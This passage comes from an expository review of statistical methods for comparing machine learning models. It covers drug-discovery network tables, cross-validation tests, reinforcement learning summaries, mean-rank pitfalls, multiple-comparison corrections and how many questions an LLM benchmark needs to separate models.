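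All seven multitask differences in the table kept their direction in the second experiment, but only two intervals still excluded one half. The median difference shrank in six of the seven pairs and stayed the same in the other. Some shrinkage is expected when a reader selects the most striking rows of a table and then looks at new results for those rows. Removing the leaked information may also have reduced the differences. Kearnes and colleagues suggest that the leak raised some median AUCs, especially for (2000, 1000) and the four-layer network, which are ahead in six of the seven pairs.

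The researchers also tried random cross-validation, which assigns compounds to training and test sets regardless of date. Here 19 of the 30 intervals exclude one half and 11 pairs remain significant after Holm's correction, but none of those 11 has a median difference above 0.010. With the date-based split, differences of up to 0.020 did not remain significant. Random splits place close chemical relatives of the test compounds in the training set, which makes the results more consistent but less representative of a drug company's work. Robinson, Glen and Lee (2020) similarly argue in *Validating the validation* that models for drug discovery are often shown to work in situations very unlike real projects.

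Even the ranking of the two simple baselines depends on the split. Logistic regression beats random forest on 14 of the 22 datasets with the date-based split, but random forest wins on 19 with the random split.

Among single-task networks in the random-split table, (2000, 100) beat (2000, 1000) on all 22 datasets, with a median difference of 0.003 and an exact p-value of about 0.0000005. The researchers had scored every network after roughly a million training steps, by which point some had begun to overfit, or memorise their training data. When they scored each network at its best step instead, (2000, 1000) won on 13 datasets and lost on 9, and the median difference was 0.000. They picked that step by looking at the test results, so these scores are somewhat optimistic. Still, the 22–0 result apparently reflected when training stopped, so even a perfectly consistent win may not show that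 one architecture is better.

By contrast, among single-task networks, (4000) beat (1000) under every split. It won on 18 datasets with the date-based split, where the median difference was 0.006, and on 19 with each way of scoring the random split, where the median differences were 0.003 and 0.002. The lead is probably real but too small to matter to most users.

### Median scores that give the wrong order

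Readers are likely to rank the networks by median AUC, the first column of numbers in the main Vertex table. Among the equally weighted multitask networks, the four-layer one has the highest median, 0.809, and (2000, 1000) is second with 0.800. But in the appendix table, which compares the two directly, the four-layer network does worse than (2000, 1000), with a median difference of −0.009 and wins on 7 of the 22 datasets.

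| Network | Median AUC | Against random forest | Against logistic regression | Against each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer | 0.809 | +0.059, 20 wins | +0.024, 14 wins | −0.009, 7 wins |
| (2000, 1000) | 0.800 | +0.071, 19 wins | +0.040, 16 wins | +0.009, 15 wins |

The four-layer network is ahead on median AUC and on wins over random forest, but behind on everything else. The last column is the best guide to which network is better, because only that column compares their scores on the same datasets. (2000, 1000) is slightly ahead there, but the exact p-value is 0.13, so the evidence is inconclusive.

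In the graph-convolution paper, one model has a higher median AUC than the baseline multitask network but loses to it on most datasets in the largest group. A graph convolution reads a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds instead of a fingerprint, and this variant passes information only between directly bonded atoms. Its median AUC is 0.908, against 0.905 for the baseline. But its median difference from the baseline is −0.003, and its sign-test interval is (0.30, 0.46), which corresponds to about 48 wins and 80 losses. The exact p-value is 0.006, and it stays below 0.05 after Holm's correction for the 14 comparisons on those datasets. Ranking by median AUC would place this variant above the baseline, even though its losses to the baseline are statistically significant, if narrow.

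### Two networks measured against logistic regression

The main Vertex table compares each of 15 networks with random forest and logistic regression, which also makes 30 comparisons. It gives much stronger evidence of differences than the table of architecture pairs. Eighteen intervals exclude one half, and nine comparisons remain significant after Holm's correction over all 30. Six of the nine are wins over random forest. The other three are wins over logistic regression by task-weighted multitask networks, with median differences between 0.036 and 0.041, about twice the largest median difference between any two architectures.

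The baseline columns can mislead a reader who uses them to compare the networks with each other. Among the task-weighted networks, (4000) beats logistic regression on 19 datasets (p = 0.0009) and (2000, 100) beats it on 14 (p = 0.29), but the direct comparison gives little evidence that (4000) is the better architecture. It wins on 13 datasets and loses on 9, with a median difference of 0.009 and a p-value of 0.52. The equally weighted networks show the same pattern. (4000) beats logistic regression on 17 datasets and (2000, 100) beats it on 14, but in the direct comparison (4000) wins on 15 and loses on 7 (p = 0.13).

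Subtracting the two networks' leads over logistic regression doesn't give the median difference between them either. The task-weighted leads are 0.036 and 0.022, a gap of 0.014, but the median of the direct differences is 0.009. The general reasons are the same as for the baseline tables in the previous section.

Bold type in these columns marks intervals that exclude one half, and a single dataset can decide whether a row gets it. The single-task (4000) network's interval is in bold because the network has 16 wins over logistic regression, with a median difference of 0.015. The task-weighted four-layer network has 15 wins, so its interval is not in bold. Kearnes and colleagues call this second network statistically indistinguishable from logistic regression, although its median difference of 0.035 is more than double the first network's.

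### Small significant differences and large non-significant ones

The graph-convolution paper reports the same statistics for groups of 128, 17 and 12 datasets, so one table shows the effect of sample size. The baseline in every row is a multitask network that takes fingerprints as input.

| Graph-convolution model | Datasets | Median difference | Interval for the win fraction | Wins–losses | Exact p |
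|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple input | 128 | −0.003 | (0.27, 0.44) | about 45–83 | 0.001 |
| Root-mean-square pooling | 17 | −0.026 | (0.13, 0.53) | 5–12 | 0.14 |
| Root-mean-square pooling | 12 | −0.007 | (0.05, 0.45) | 2–10 | 0.04 |
| Standard model | 128 | 0.000 | (0.42, 0.59) | about 65–63 | 0.93 |
| Standard model | 12 | +0.004 | (0.32, 0.81) | 7–5 | 0.77 |

The "simple" model receives only atom types, bond types and distances between atoms. Root-mean-square pooling is one way to combine atom features into a description of the whole molecule. The counts for 128 datasets are approximate because a tie or two would hardly change the printed interval.

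The second difference is almost nine times as large as the first, but only the first is significant. The second model also lost on a larger share of its datasets, 71% against 65%. If it had lost on 71% of 128 datasets, its p-value would be below 0.0001. If the simple model had lost on 11 of 17 datasets, also 65%, its p-value would be 0.33. The difference in significance comes from the number of datasets and is little evidence of which change to the model did more harm.

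Large differences are also more likely to arise by chance in the group of 17. Each of those datasets has about 30 active compounds among 15,000, and an AUC computed from 30 actives has a standard error of roughly 0.04. Part of that error cancels in the difference because both models rank the same compounds, but the median of −0.026 over these 17 datasets is still far less certain than the median of −0.003 over the 128 larger datasets.

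Six of the 11 graph-convolution models have intervals that exclude one half on the 128 datasets, all on the losing side. One does on the 17 datasets and one on the 12. The median differences are between 0.000 and −0.011 on the 128 datasets and reach −0.026 on the 17, yet a reader who counted significant losses would conclude that graph convolutions do worst on the largest group.

Kearnes, McCloskey and colleagues point out that many models significantly worse than the baseline had very small median differences. They conclude that their graph convolutions do not consistently outperform the best fingerprint-based models, and they present graph convolutions as a new approach with room for improvement.

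They are less careful when they describe the standard model as statistically indistinguishable from the baseline on all three groups, because the evidence differs so much between groups. On 128 datasets the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.59 and the median difference is zero to three decimal places, which is good evidence that the two models perform about equally well. On 12 datasets the interval runs from 0.32 to 0.81, so the standard model could be clearly better or clearly worse.

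### What the Vertex researchers concluded

Kearnes and colleagues note that no architecture in their table of 30 pairs significantly improved on all the others. They infer that the best choice depends heavily on the data, and they decline to draw general conclusions about the architectures. They advise treating published best practices as a starting point and building a model for each dataset, especially where performance on each task matters commercially. The recalculation supports their caution and suggests that even bolding ten intervals was slightly too lenient.

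They make one exception, for the task-weighted (2000, 1000) network, which has the highest median AUC in the main table, 0.821. They say that it consistently improves on logistic regression, random forest and its own single-task version. The first two claims hold up well, with 19 and 21 wins out of 22. Against its single-task version, the network has 17 wins and a p-value of 0.017, which becomes 0.17 after Holm's correction for the ten comparisons between multitask networks and their single-task counterparts. None of the other nine comparisons is significant after the correction either.

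The network is also ahead of each of the four other task-weighted architectures, with 15 to 17 wins and median differences from 0.005 to 0.020. That makes it a sensible default, but it does not show that the network would come first on another company's data.

### A fuller row

Other papers report some of what the 2016 format leaves out, usually in separate places. *A Comparative Evaluation Framework Integrating Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, which screens HIV-related compounds, shows Holm-corrected p-values in a heat map and effect sizes in another chart, so readers have to match the two. *Open-source platform to benchmark fingerprints for ligand-based virtual screening* tests all 91 pairs of 14 fingerprints on 88 biological targets and warns that a statistically significant difference may not matter in practice.

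*CADEngBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems on engineering design tasks, clearly states its family of comparisons. Its eight models make 28 pairs on each metric, and it applies Holm's correction to each set of 28. After correction, it reports between 12 and 18 significant pairs on four of the metrics and none on a fifth. It adds that these counts do not show how large the differences are, and that finding none on the fifth metric reflects insufficient evidence, not equal performance.

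The closest precedent for a single complete row is a cell in the all-pairs grid of Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues, described earlier. They require that a pair's cell never change when models join or leave the table. A raw p-value meets that requirement, but an adjusted one can't, because it depends on the family. Printing both, with the size of the family, gives readers a number that stays fixed and another that accounts for the search. Here are three of the 30 Vertex pairs in that layout:

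| Comparison | Wins–losses–ties | Median difference in AUC | Exact p | Adjusted p, family of 10 | Adjusted p, family of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task: (4000) minus (1000) | 18–4–0 | +0.006 | 0.0043 | 0.043 | 0.13 |
| Task-weighted: (2000, 1000) minus (2000, 100) | 17–5–0 | +0.020 | 0.017 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Single-task: four-layer minus (2000, 100) | 10–11–1 | −0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

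The family of ten contains the architecture pairs within one training scheme, and the family of 30 contains the pairs from all the schemes. The first two rows look alike in the original format, which shows both intervals, (0.61, 0.93) and (0.57, 0.90), in bold. The recalculated table shows that the first row is significant only in the smaller family and that its difference is tiny. The second row has the largest median difference of all 30 pairs but weaker evidence. Someone who needs an AUC improvement of at least 0.01 would ignore the first row and might well run more tests on the second.

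The third row includes a tie. The original table doesn't mark it, and the rule for ties appears only in the methods section, so a reader would have to infer the tie from the interval.

The layout still lacks an interval for the median difference, which would show whether the 0.020 could plausibly be 0.005 or 0.040. Computing it requires each network's AUC on each of the 22 datasets, which the paper does not print. A supplementary file of 17 models by 22 datasets would be enough and would let readers compare any two rows of the main table directly.

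## Experiments on the comparison methods themselves

Readers can rarely tell from a published table whether its statistical test works, because nobody knows which of the models are really equal. Researchers can check a test by constructing pairs of equal models and counting how often the test shows a difference. They can also repeat a comparison with more training runs, or with different competing models in the table, and see whether the conclusion changes.

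### Tests on resampled data

The oldest of these experiments test methods for comparing two learning algorithms on one small dataset. A researcher with a few hundred examples usually splits them into training and test sets several times and scores both algorithms on each split. Each split gives a paired difference in score. These differences are not independent, because the splits reuse the same examples, so they violate an assumption of the ordinary *t* test.

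*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) measured false-positive rates on simulated samples of 300 examples. Two simulated algorithms, A and B, had the same overall error rate, but A made most of its mistakes on one half of the population and B on the other half. A sample with too many examples from one half therefore made one algorithm look better. The "resampled" *t* test, popular at the time, randomly divided the same sample many times. Any imbalance in the sample carried over to every division, but the test treated each division as new evidence. Its false-positive rate was far above 5% and rose with the number of divisions.

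A second experiment used two real algorithms, C4.5 and nearest neighbour. Nearest neighbour gives a new example the label of the most similar training example. On each of three datasets, Dietterich handicapped the better algorithm until the two were equally accurate. He then compared them with ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts, or folds, and tests on each fold after training on the other nine. Any two training sets therefore share eight folds. A *t* test on the ten differences in accuracy produced up to twice the intended number of false positives.

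McNemar's test on a single division stayed within the 5% limit. So did a new test that Dietterich proposed, 5×2 cross-validation. The researcher cuts the data in half, trains on each half and tests on the other, and does this five times with new halves. The statistic is

*t* = *d* / √((*s*₁² + … + *s*₅²)/5),

where *d* is the first of the ten differences and *s*ᵢ² is the variance of the two differences in repetition *i*. The result is significant at 0.05 if *t* is beyond ±2.57. The price is low power. On one dataset, the valid tests detected a gap of about ten percentage points only a third of the time.

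Because the numerator uses only one of the ten differences, the result can depend on the order of the pairs. Suppose the five pairs of differences, in percentage points, are (3, 1), (2, 0), (4, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The denominator is 1.26, so *t* is 2.37, which is not significant. If the third pair had come first, *t* would be 3.16, which is significant. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 × 2 cv F Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, noticed that the result could depend on factors that should not affect it, and proposed a version that combines all ten differences. It divides the sum of their squares by twice the sum of the five variances, which gives 3.25 here (*p* ≈ 0.10) in any order. In Alpaydin's simulations, this version had fewer false positives and more power than the original test.

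### Twenty-five scores from one dataset

Drug-discovery researchers have since proposed a protocol for larger datasets. Ash, Wognum and colleagues (2025), in *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning in Small Molecule Drug Discovery*, recommend it for datasets of 500 to 100,000 molecules:

1. Run five-fold cross-validation five times with different folds, using the same folds for every method. Each method then has 25 scores.
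2. Apply a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which separates the variation due to the methods from the variation due to the folds. What remains is the noise.
3. Use that noise estimate in Tukey's test of all pairs, and report an interval for each difference in means.

They considered 5×2 cross-validation unsuitable for modern datasets, because training on half the data gives poor performance estimates and the test has little power. The benchmark in their experiment was a more elaborate form of cross-validation that estimates the variance accurately but takes too much computing for routine use. Five repeats of five-fold cross-validation came reasonably close to this benchmark, and estimated the variance more accurately and stably than 5×2 cross-validation or McNemar's procedure. They concluded that the 25 resulting scores are independent enough for testing.

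Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, found otherwise for similar designs. They sampled 100 to 2,000 examples from four datasets covering handwritten digits, brain scans, forest cover and metabolic pathways. They made two copies of each sample and scrambled the same share of labels in each, but for different examples, so that models trained on the two copies had the same expected accuracy. Varying the dataset, sample size, noise level and tuning method gave 420 scenarios.

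With one round of ten-fold cross-validation, the paired *t* test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave a significant difference between two equally good models about 19% of the time. With 30 rounds, the rate rose to 77%. Equally good models nearly always differ slightly on any one sample, and more rounds measure that accidental difference more precisely. The tests then count this precision as evidence of a difference in the whole population.

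A short calculation shows how serious this could be for 25 scores. If the differences on any two folds have correlation ρ and sample variance *s*², the variance of the average of *J* differences is about

*s*² × (1/*J* + ρ/(1 − ρ)).

The ordinary *t* test ignores the correlation ρ between scores. The corrected resampled *t* test, an older remedy, sets ρ to the share of the data in one fold. Under that assumption, the ordinary test should have a false-positive rate of 15% for one round of ten-fold cross-validation and 74% for 30 rounds, close to the measured 19% and 77%. For five rounds of five folds, the predicted rate is about 45% for a single pair of methods, and the standard error should be 2.7 times as large as the one that treats the 25 scores as independent.

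Ash and colleagues illustrate their protocol on 2,173 compounds with measured solubility. ChemProp is a neural network that takes molecular graphs as input, and LightGBM combines many decision trees. Recall here is the share of soluble compounds that a model identifies correctly. The last column below shows their intervals widened by a factor of 2.7.

| Comparison | Measure | Difference and printed interval | Approximate corrected interval |
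|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProp minus LightGBM | R² | 0.15 (0.13 to 0.17) | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| ChemProp minus LightGBM | Recall | 0.17 (0.15 to 0.19) | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| Multitask minus single-task ChemProp | R² | 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.02) | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Multitask minus single-task ChemProp | Recall | −0.08 (−0.10 to −0.06) | −0.13 to −0.03 |
| Multitask minus single-task ChemProp | Precision | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.03) | −0.02 to 0.06 |

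The large differences remain clearly significant after the correction, and only the small gain in precision becomes doubtful. The table also supports the advice of Ash and colleagues to choose measures that match the decision a chemist must make. The two versions of ChemProp have the same R², but the multitask version misses eight more of every hundred soluble compounds.

Zeng and colleagues propose the SHARP test, which splits the dataset into two halves that share no examples, cross-validates within each half, and averages the differences in each. The two averages are independent, so repeating the procedure with new halves makes it possible to estimate both the variance and the correlation. SHARP kept false positives near 5% in nearly all scenarios, and its power was 27.8 percentage points higher than that of the 5×2 *t* test. The corrected *t* test had a false-positive rate clearly above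 5% in 19% of scenarios with five folds and 44% with ten. However, it trains the models on nearly all the data, while SHARP trains them on less than half and could miss the advantage of a model that improves faster with more data.

Zeng and colleagues reviewed 210 biomedical studies that tested differences between cross-validated models, all in journals with an impact factor of at least 15. Of these, 204 made the mistake of ignoring the correlation between folds. Those studies' findings may still be correct, since a large difference can remain significant under a valid test.

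In a table with many datasets, the problem disappears if each dataset contributes one score, averaged over its folds. The folds then only make that score more precise. Zeng and colleagues recommend a Wilcoxon test across datasets when there are more than five. With two to five, they suggest a valid test on each dataset and an informal check that the results agree.

*Even More Thoughts on ML Method Comparisons*, a post on the blog Practical Cheminformatics, applies the 25-score protocol to eight methods on six datasets. Its charts colour the best method blue, the methods that differ significantly from it red, and the "equivalent" ones grey, though "not shown to differ" would be a more accurate label. A reader objected that laboratory measurements can be wrong by a factor of three, which may make a significant difference irrelevant, and suggested that the grey group should be wider. The blog's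 author agreed that measurement error matters but saw no reason to drop the tests. The reader's concern is about the practical margin, which no significance test can determine.

### Averages, ranks and incompatible scales

Ash and colleagues prefer tests of means to rank-based tests for three main reasons. A difference in means is an effect size that a chemist can interpret, and the same procedure gives its interval, while intervals are harder to get for rank-based tests. Tests of means are also more powerful when their assumptions hold, and they tolerate moderate violations. Finally, rank-based tests have assumptions too, including independent samples, so switching to ranks doesn't help with correlated folds.

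These are good reasons when all the scores come from one dataset, but they are much weaker for a table that spans several. In another example from the same paper, a simple formula predicts a compound's solubility from how readily it dissolves in oil compared with water. The squared correlation between the two quantities is 0.68 on a public dataset whose values span 13 powers of ten, but it falls to 0.33 if the analyst keeps only the three powers of ten typical of drug projects. The formula is the same in both cases, so an average of such scores over datasets depends partly on how wide a range of values each dataset covers.

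Averaging errors can be even worse. Suppose B lowers the mean absolute error by 0.1 log units on each of four solubility datasets, but raises it by 2 percentage points on a fifth dataset, which measures how much of a drug binds to blood proteins. The average change is an increase of 0.32, which has no meaningful unit and makes B look worse. Counting wins gives B four out of five. The Wilcoxon test would still rank the change of 2 above the changes of 0.1, although they are in different units.

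The choice between means and win counts depends on the unit of replication. Means suit repeated scores on one dataset, but win counts are safer for a table of unlike datasets. If the scores share a scale that users care about, such as accuracy on similar tasks, the mean difference is worth reporting next to the win count.

### Medians from a few training runs

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the usual benchmark is a set of Atari video games. Researchers convert each score to a scale on which 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's result. For years, papers averaged the scores from a few training runs on each game, then reported the median across games.

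Agarwal and colleagues (2021) tested how stable those medians were in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games, then repeatedly sampled as many runs as the original papers had used, between 5 and 20. The medians varied widely from sample to sample. Some published medians were far above what the 100 runs implied, and others were far below.

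The median wastes most of the data. With 26 games, it is the midpoint between the 13th and 14th ranked game averages, so training noise in one or two games passes almost directly into the result. The other games affect it only by falling above or below the middle.

Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean instead, which pools the scores from all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, it averages the middle 130 of 260 scores. It needs fewer runs than the median to reach the same precision, and a few extreme scores cannot dominate it as they can a plain mean.

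The interquartile mean can also hide failures. An algorithm that fails completely on six of the 26 games can have the same interquartile mean as one that does only moderately badly on them, because those runs fall in the discarded quarter either way. Subtracting interquartile means has the same weakness as subtracting medians, since it doesn't compare the algorithms game by game. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) therefore adds performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that score above each threshold. If one algorithm's curve is higher at every threshold, its lead doesn't depend on the choice of summary.

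To compute intervals, Agarwal and colleagues resample the runs separately within each game and keep the games fixed. When they checked coverage, the intervals were too narrow with three runs, which agrees with the earlier arithmetic for Brilliantov and colleagues' harness comparisons. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons but warns that it generally needs more data than a *t* interval to give narrow intervals. With few runs, though, bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow rather than too wide.

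Correcting for many comparisons may not help either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests applying Bonferroni to bootstrap percentile intervals. But with three runs on one task, the uncorrected 95% interval for the mean already stretches from the worst run to the best, and no resampled mean can fall outside that range. The corrected interval is therefore the same, however many comparisons the table has.

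### Requiring two tests at once

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, uses a more cautious rule for comparisons with few runs. Du trains the baseline and the new variant with the same random seeds and records one difference per seed. The variant counts as an improvement only if the BCa bootstrap interval for the mean difference lies entirely above zero and a sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05.

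The sign-flip test assumes that, if the models are equal, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The analyst recomputes the mean difference under every possible pattern of signs and counts how many patterns give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed mean. In the running example of 11 datasets, 318 of the 2,048 patterns do, so *p* = 0.155. The sign test gave 0.227 and the Wilcoxon test 0.147.

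Du tried the rule with three seeds on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), CIFAR-10N (the same photographs with human labelling errors) and AG News (news headlines). The changes tested were standard training techniques. Label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less certain of each label, augmentation alters the training images at random, and word dropout hides some of the words.

| Dataset and change | Mean gain (points) | BCa interval | Sign-flip p | Unpaired *t*-test p |
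|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing and augmentation | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N, label smoothing | 1.02 | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10N, smoothing and augmentation | 0.93 | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| AG News, label smoothing | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News, smoothing and word dropout | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

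All six gains fail the rule, although five of the intervals lie above zero. Three differences have only eight sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25, and even a gain of 20 points on every seed would fail. The values of 0.24 come from sampling the patterns at random instead of listing all eight.

Du suggests that the rule can detect moderate effects from five seeds, but like the sign test, it needs at least six, and with six, all the differences must be positive. A new method with a 90% chance of winning on any one seed wins on all six only 53% of the time.

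Dropping the sign-flip test would be too lenient. Comparing two equal models would then lead to a false claim of improvement at least 12.5% of the time, which is the chance that all three differences are positive.

The experiment provides little evidence about false positives in practice. In Du's "no-improvement" cases, the baseline and the variant were identical and used the same seed, so every difference was exactly zero and no test could have produced a false positive. Training the same model with two different sets of seeds would have been a real trial. It is also unclear whether the *t* test's significant results for both AG News gains were wrong, because nobody knows the true effect of those changes. The rule does restrain claims based on three runs, but a researcher could decide to withhold those claims without running any experiments.

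### Mean ranks that depend on the other models

The Nemenyi test compares two models by their average ranks among all the models in the table. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, constructed cases in which this method gives badly wrong results.

In the first example, algorithm A scores 50% and algorithm B scores 80% on ten datasets, and the scores are reversed on ten others. Any sensible test of A and B alone gives *p* = 1. Three more algorithms are then added to the comparison. They all rank between A and B on the first ten datasets, and on the last ten, two of them rank above both and one below both. B's average rank is now 1.5 places better than A's, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so B is significantly better according to the average-rank test.

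Researchers can produce this effect without meaning to. Suppose a paper compares a new algorithm with an established rival and includes *k* weaker variants of the new one. When the rival wins a dataset, it finishes one place ahead of the new algorithm. When the new algorithm wins, its variants may also beat the rival, which then finishes *k* + 1 places behind. If there are three such variants and the two algorithms each win 10 of 20 datasets, the new algorithm's average rank is better by (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 places, which is again enough for significance.

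The extra models can also hide a real difference. In the second example, B is truly better than A and beats it on about 86% of datasets. The other three models are far better than both. Over 20 datasets, a sign test detects B's advantage 94% of the time, and the mean-rank test detects it 4.6% of the time. With five models in the table, the variance in the mean-rank formula is five times that in the sign test, so B would have to win on all 20 datasets for the mean-rank test to detect the difference.

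The third example uses real results for seven classifiers on 54 datasets. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with a more elaborate version, hidden naive Bayes, in ten tables, each of which also included a different two of the other five classifiers. The difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes was significant in only seven of the ten tables, although the Wilcoxon p-value for these two methods is 0.0002 in all of them.

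They recommend the Wilcoxon or sign test for each pair, and they still want a correction for the number of comparisons.

### Swapping one classifier for another

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues showed that this recommendation doesn't make the results fully stable. They used published accuracies on 108 time series datasets and compared pairs of methods with the Wilcoxon test and Holm's correction. In one table, InceptionTime, a deep learning method, had a better average rank than DrCIF, which summarises intervals of each series, but the difference was not significant. When STSF replaced ResNet in the table, DrCIF had the better average rank and the difference was significant. ResNet is a weaker deep learning method and STSF is a weaker interval method, so including either one favoured the stronger method of its type, as the weaker variants do in the mean-rank example.

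They then took four strong classifiers, including DrCIF and MultiROCKET, and added every possible set of four others from a pool of 19, which gave 3,876 tables. Across these tables, the original four classifiers showed four different patterns of significance among themselves. The most common pattern appeared in 1,876 tables, or 48%, and the others in 31%, 18% and 3%.

The p-values in their five-classifier grid are enough to reproduce the effect. Removing ROCKET from the table changes the verdict on two pairs that don't include it:

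| Pair | Uncorrected p | Holm-adjusted p, all five classifiers | Holm-adjusted p, without ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.0149 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| H-InceptionTime and InceptionTime | 0.0489 | 0.147 | 0.049 |

Their alternative is the grid itself, which they call the Multiple Comparison Matrix. It orders the classifiers by average accuracy, so the order of any two doesn't depend on the rest. A cell's colour shows the mean difference, and bold type marks uncorrected Wilcoxon p-values below 0.05. In the five-classifier grid, eight of the ten pairs are in bold, and six remain significant after Holm's correction. The matrix fixes the instability, but ordering by average accuracy brings back the problem of averaging over unlike datasets.

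Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also object in principle to corrections for multiple comparisons. A researcher could add irrelevant models to a table until the new method is not significantly worse than the best existing one. Two papers could reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models from the same scores. A proper correction would also have to count every variant the researchers tried and discarded, which is hardly feasible.

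### Why a corrected result depends on the family

A family-wise guarantee covers a whole set of comparisons, so the threshold has to depend on that set. The mean-rank test is at fault because the other models change the measured gap between A and B. With the Wilcoxon test and Holm's correction, they change only the threshold that the p-value for A and B has to meet. In the table above, the uncorrected p-values stay the same when ROCKET is removed.

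Holm's procedure also makes the threshold depend on the other p-values, and that accounts for all the variation in the 3,876 tables. Each table has eight classifiers and therefore 28 pairs, so a plain Bonferroni correction would always use the same threshold, 0.05/28 or about 0.0018, and which pairs count as significant would never change. The pairs that changed were therefore ones with p-values between 0.0018 and 0.05 that Holm's procedure sometimes added. Someone who values stability more than power can use Bonferroni with a fixed family.

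The trick of adding irrelevant models misleads only readers who take "not significant" to mean "equal". An equivalence test is no easier to pass when the table has more models. Ash and colleagues address the opposite trick of printing only a few favourable comparisons out of many. They ask researchers to apply Tukey's test to every comparison they originally examined, even if the paper shows only some of them. When a study uses several performance measures, they also divide the significance level of the analysis of variance by the number of measures.

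The objection about discarded variants is harder to answer, because no published table records them all. They may make even a corrected p-value too optimistic, but that is a poor reason to use an uncorrected one. A full matrix of the 24 classifiers that Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues drew on would have 276 pairs, and if the classifiers were all equally good, about 14 of those pairs would be in bold by chance.

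## How many gaps in large benchmark tables stand out from noise

Current benchmarks are often much larger than the 22 Vertex datasets. A language model may answer 12,000 questions, and a study of tabular data may cover 142 datasets. Tests have more power at that size, but researchers still can't separate many pairs of models. The number of such pairs depends on how many units the benchmark has, how closely related the models are and what the test counts as a unit.

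### The resolution of a benchmark

When two models answer the same questions, each question gives a paired difference of 1, 0 or −1. Let σ be the standard deviation of these differences and δ the gap in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ at the 0.05 level, a benchmark needs about

*N** = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ)²

questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* puts the observed gap into this formula and divides the benchmark's actual number of questions by *N**. If the result is at least 1, the pair is resolved.

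This ratio can be converted to a p-value. A ratio of 1 means the gap is 2.80 standard errors wide, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. An unresolved gap can therefore still be significant at the 0.05 level.

The first analysis covers five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They answered questions from four benchmarks of science, commonsense reasoning and arithmetic on a public leaderboard. Five models make ten pairs, and comparing each pair on all four benchmarks gives 40 comparisons. The last column applies a Bonferroni correction for all 40.

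| Gap in accuracy | Pairs | Unresolved | Unresolved after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| More than 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 40 | 11 | 14 |

All seven of the closest pairs have an exact p-value above 0.05. In one of these pairs, Gemma 7B leads Llama 3 8B by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions on HellaSwag, which asks models to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. The approximate version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054, so whether this gap is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the version used. Resolving a gap of this size would take about 20,000 questions.

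The formula is more useful before an evaluation, when the researcher can set δ to the smallest gap that matters. If two models are expected to score 65% and 60%, and the correlation between their results on the same question is 0.3, the formula gives 1,028 questions. Several common calculators report the sample size per model for separate groups, which is 736 here. A user who multiplies that by 1 − 0.3 to allow for the pairing gets 515, about half the number needed, because the per-model figure includes the variance of one model's scores, while a difference includes the variance of both.

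### Ten neighbours on MMLU-Pro

The second analysis uses a later version of the same leaderboard and covers the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 difficult multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. It compares each model with the one ranked just below it. The third column gives the number of questions that only the higher-ranked model answered correctly, followed by the number that only the lower-ranked model did.

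| Ranks | Gap (points) | Questions only one got right | Exact p | Questions needed | Questions needed, clustered by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 253–111 | < 0.0001 | 1,697 | 2,327 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 284–76 | < 0.0001 | 778 | 778 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 32–20 | 0.13 | 34,092 | 40,660 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 1,871–1,076 | < 0.0001 | 433 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 1,680–1,454 | < 0.0001 | 5,787 | 39,009 |
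| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 1,449–1,439 | 0.87 | 2.7 million | over 10 million |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 352–242 | < 0.0001 | 4,628 | 4,628 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 787–684 | 0.008 | 13,086 | 24,632 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 1,227–1,200 | 0.60 | 314,370 | over 1 million |

Four of the nine pairs are unresolved because they need more than 12,032 questions. The p-value for ranks 8 and 9 is 0.008, or 0.031 after Holm's correction for nine comparisons. With the ordinary 0.05 threshold, three pairs would be unresolved instead of four.

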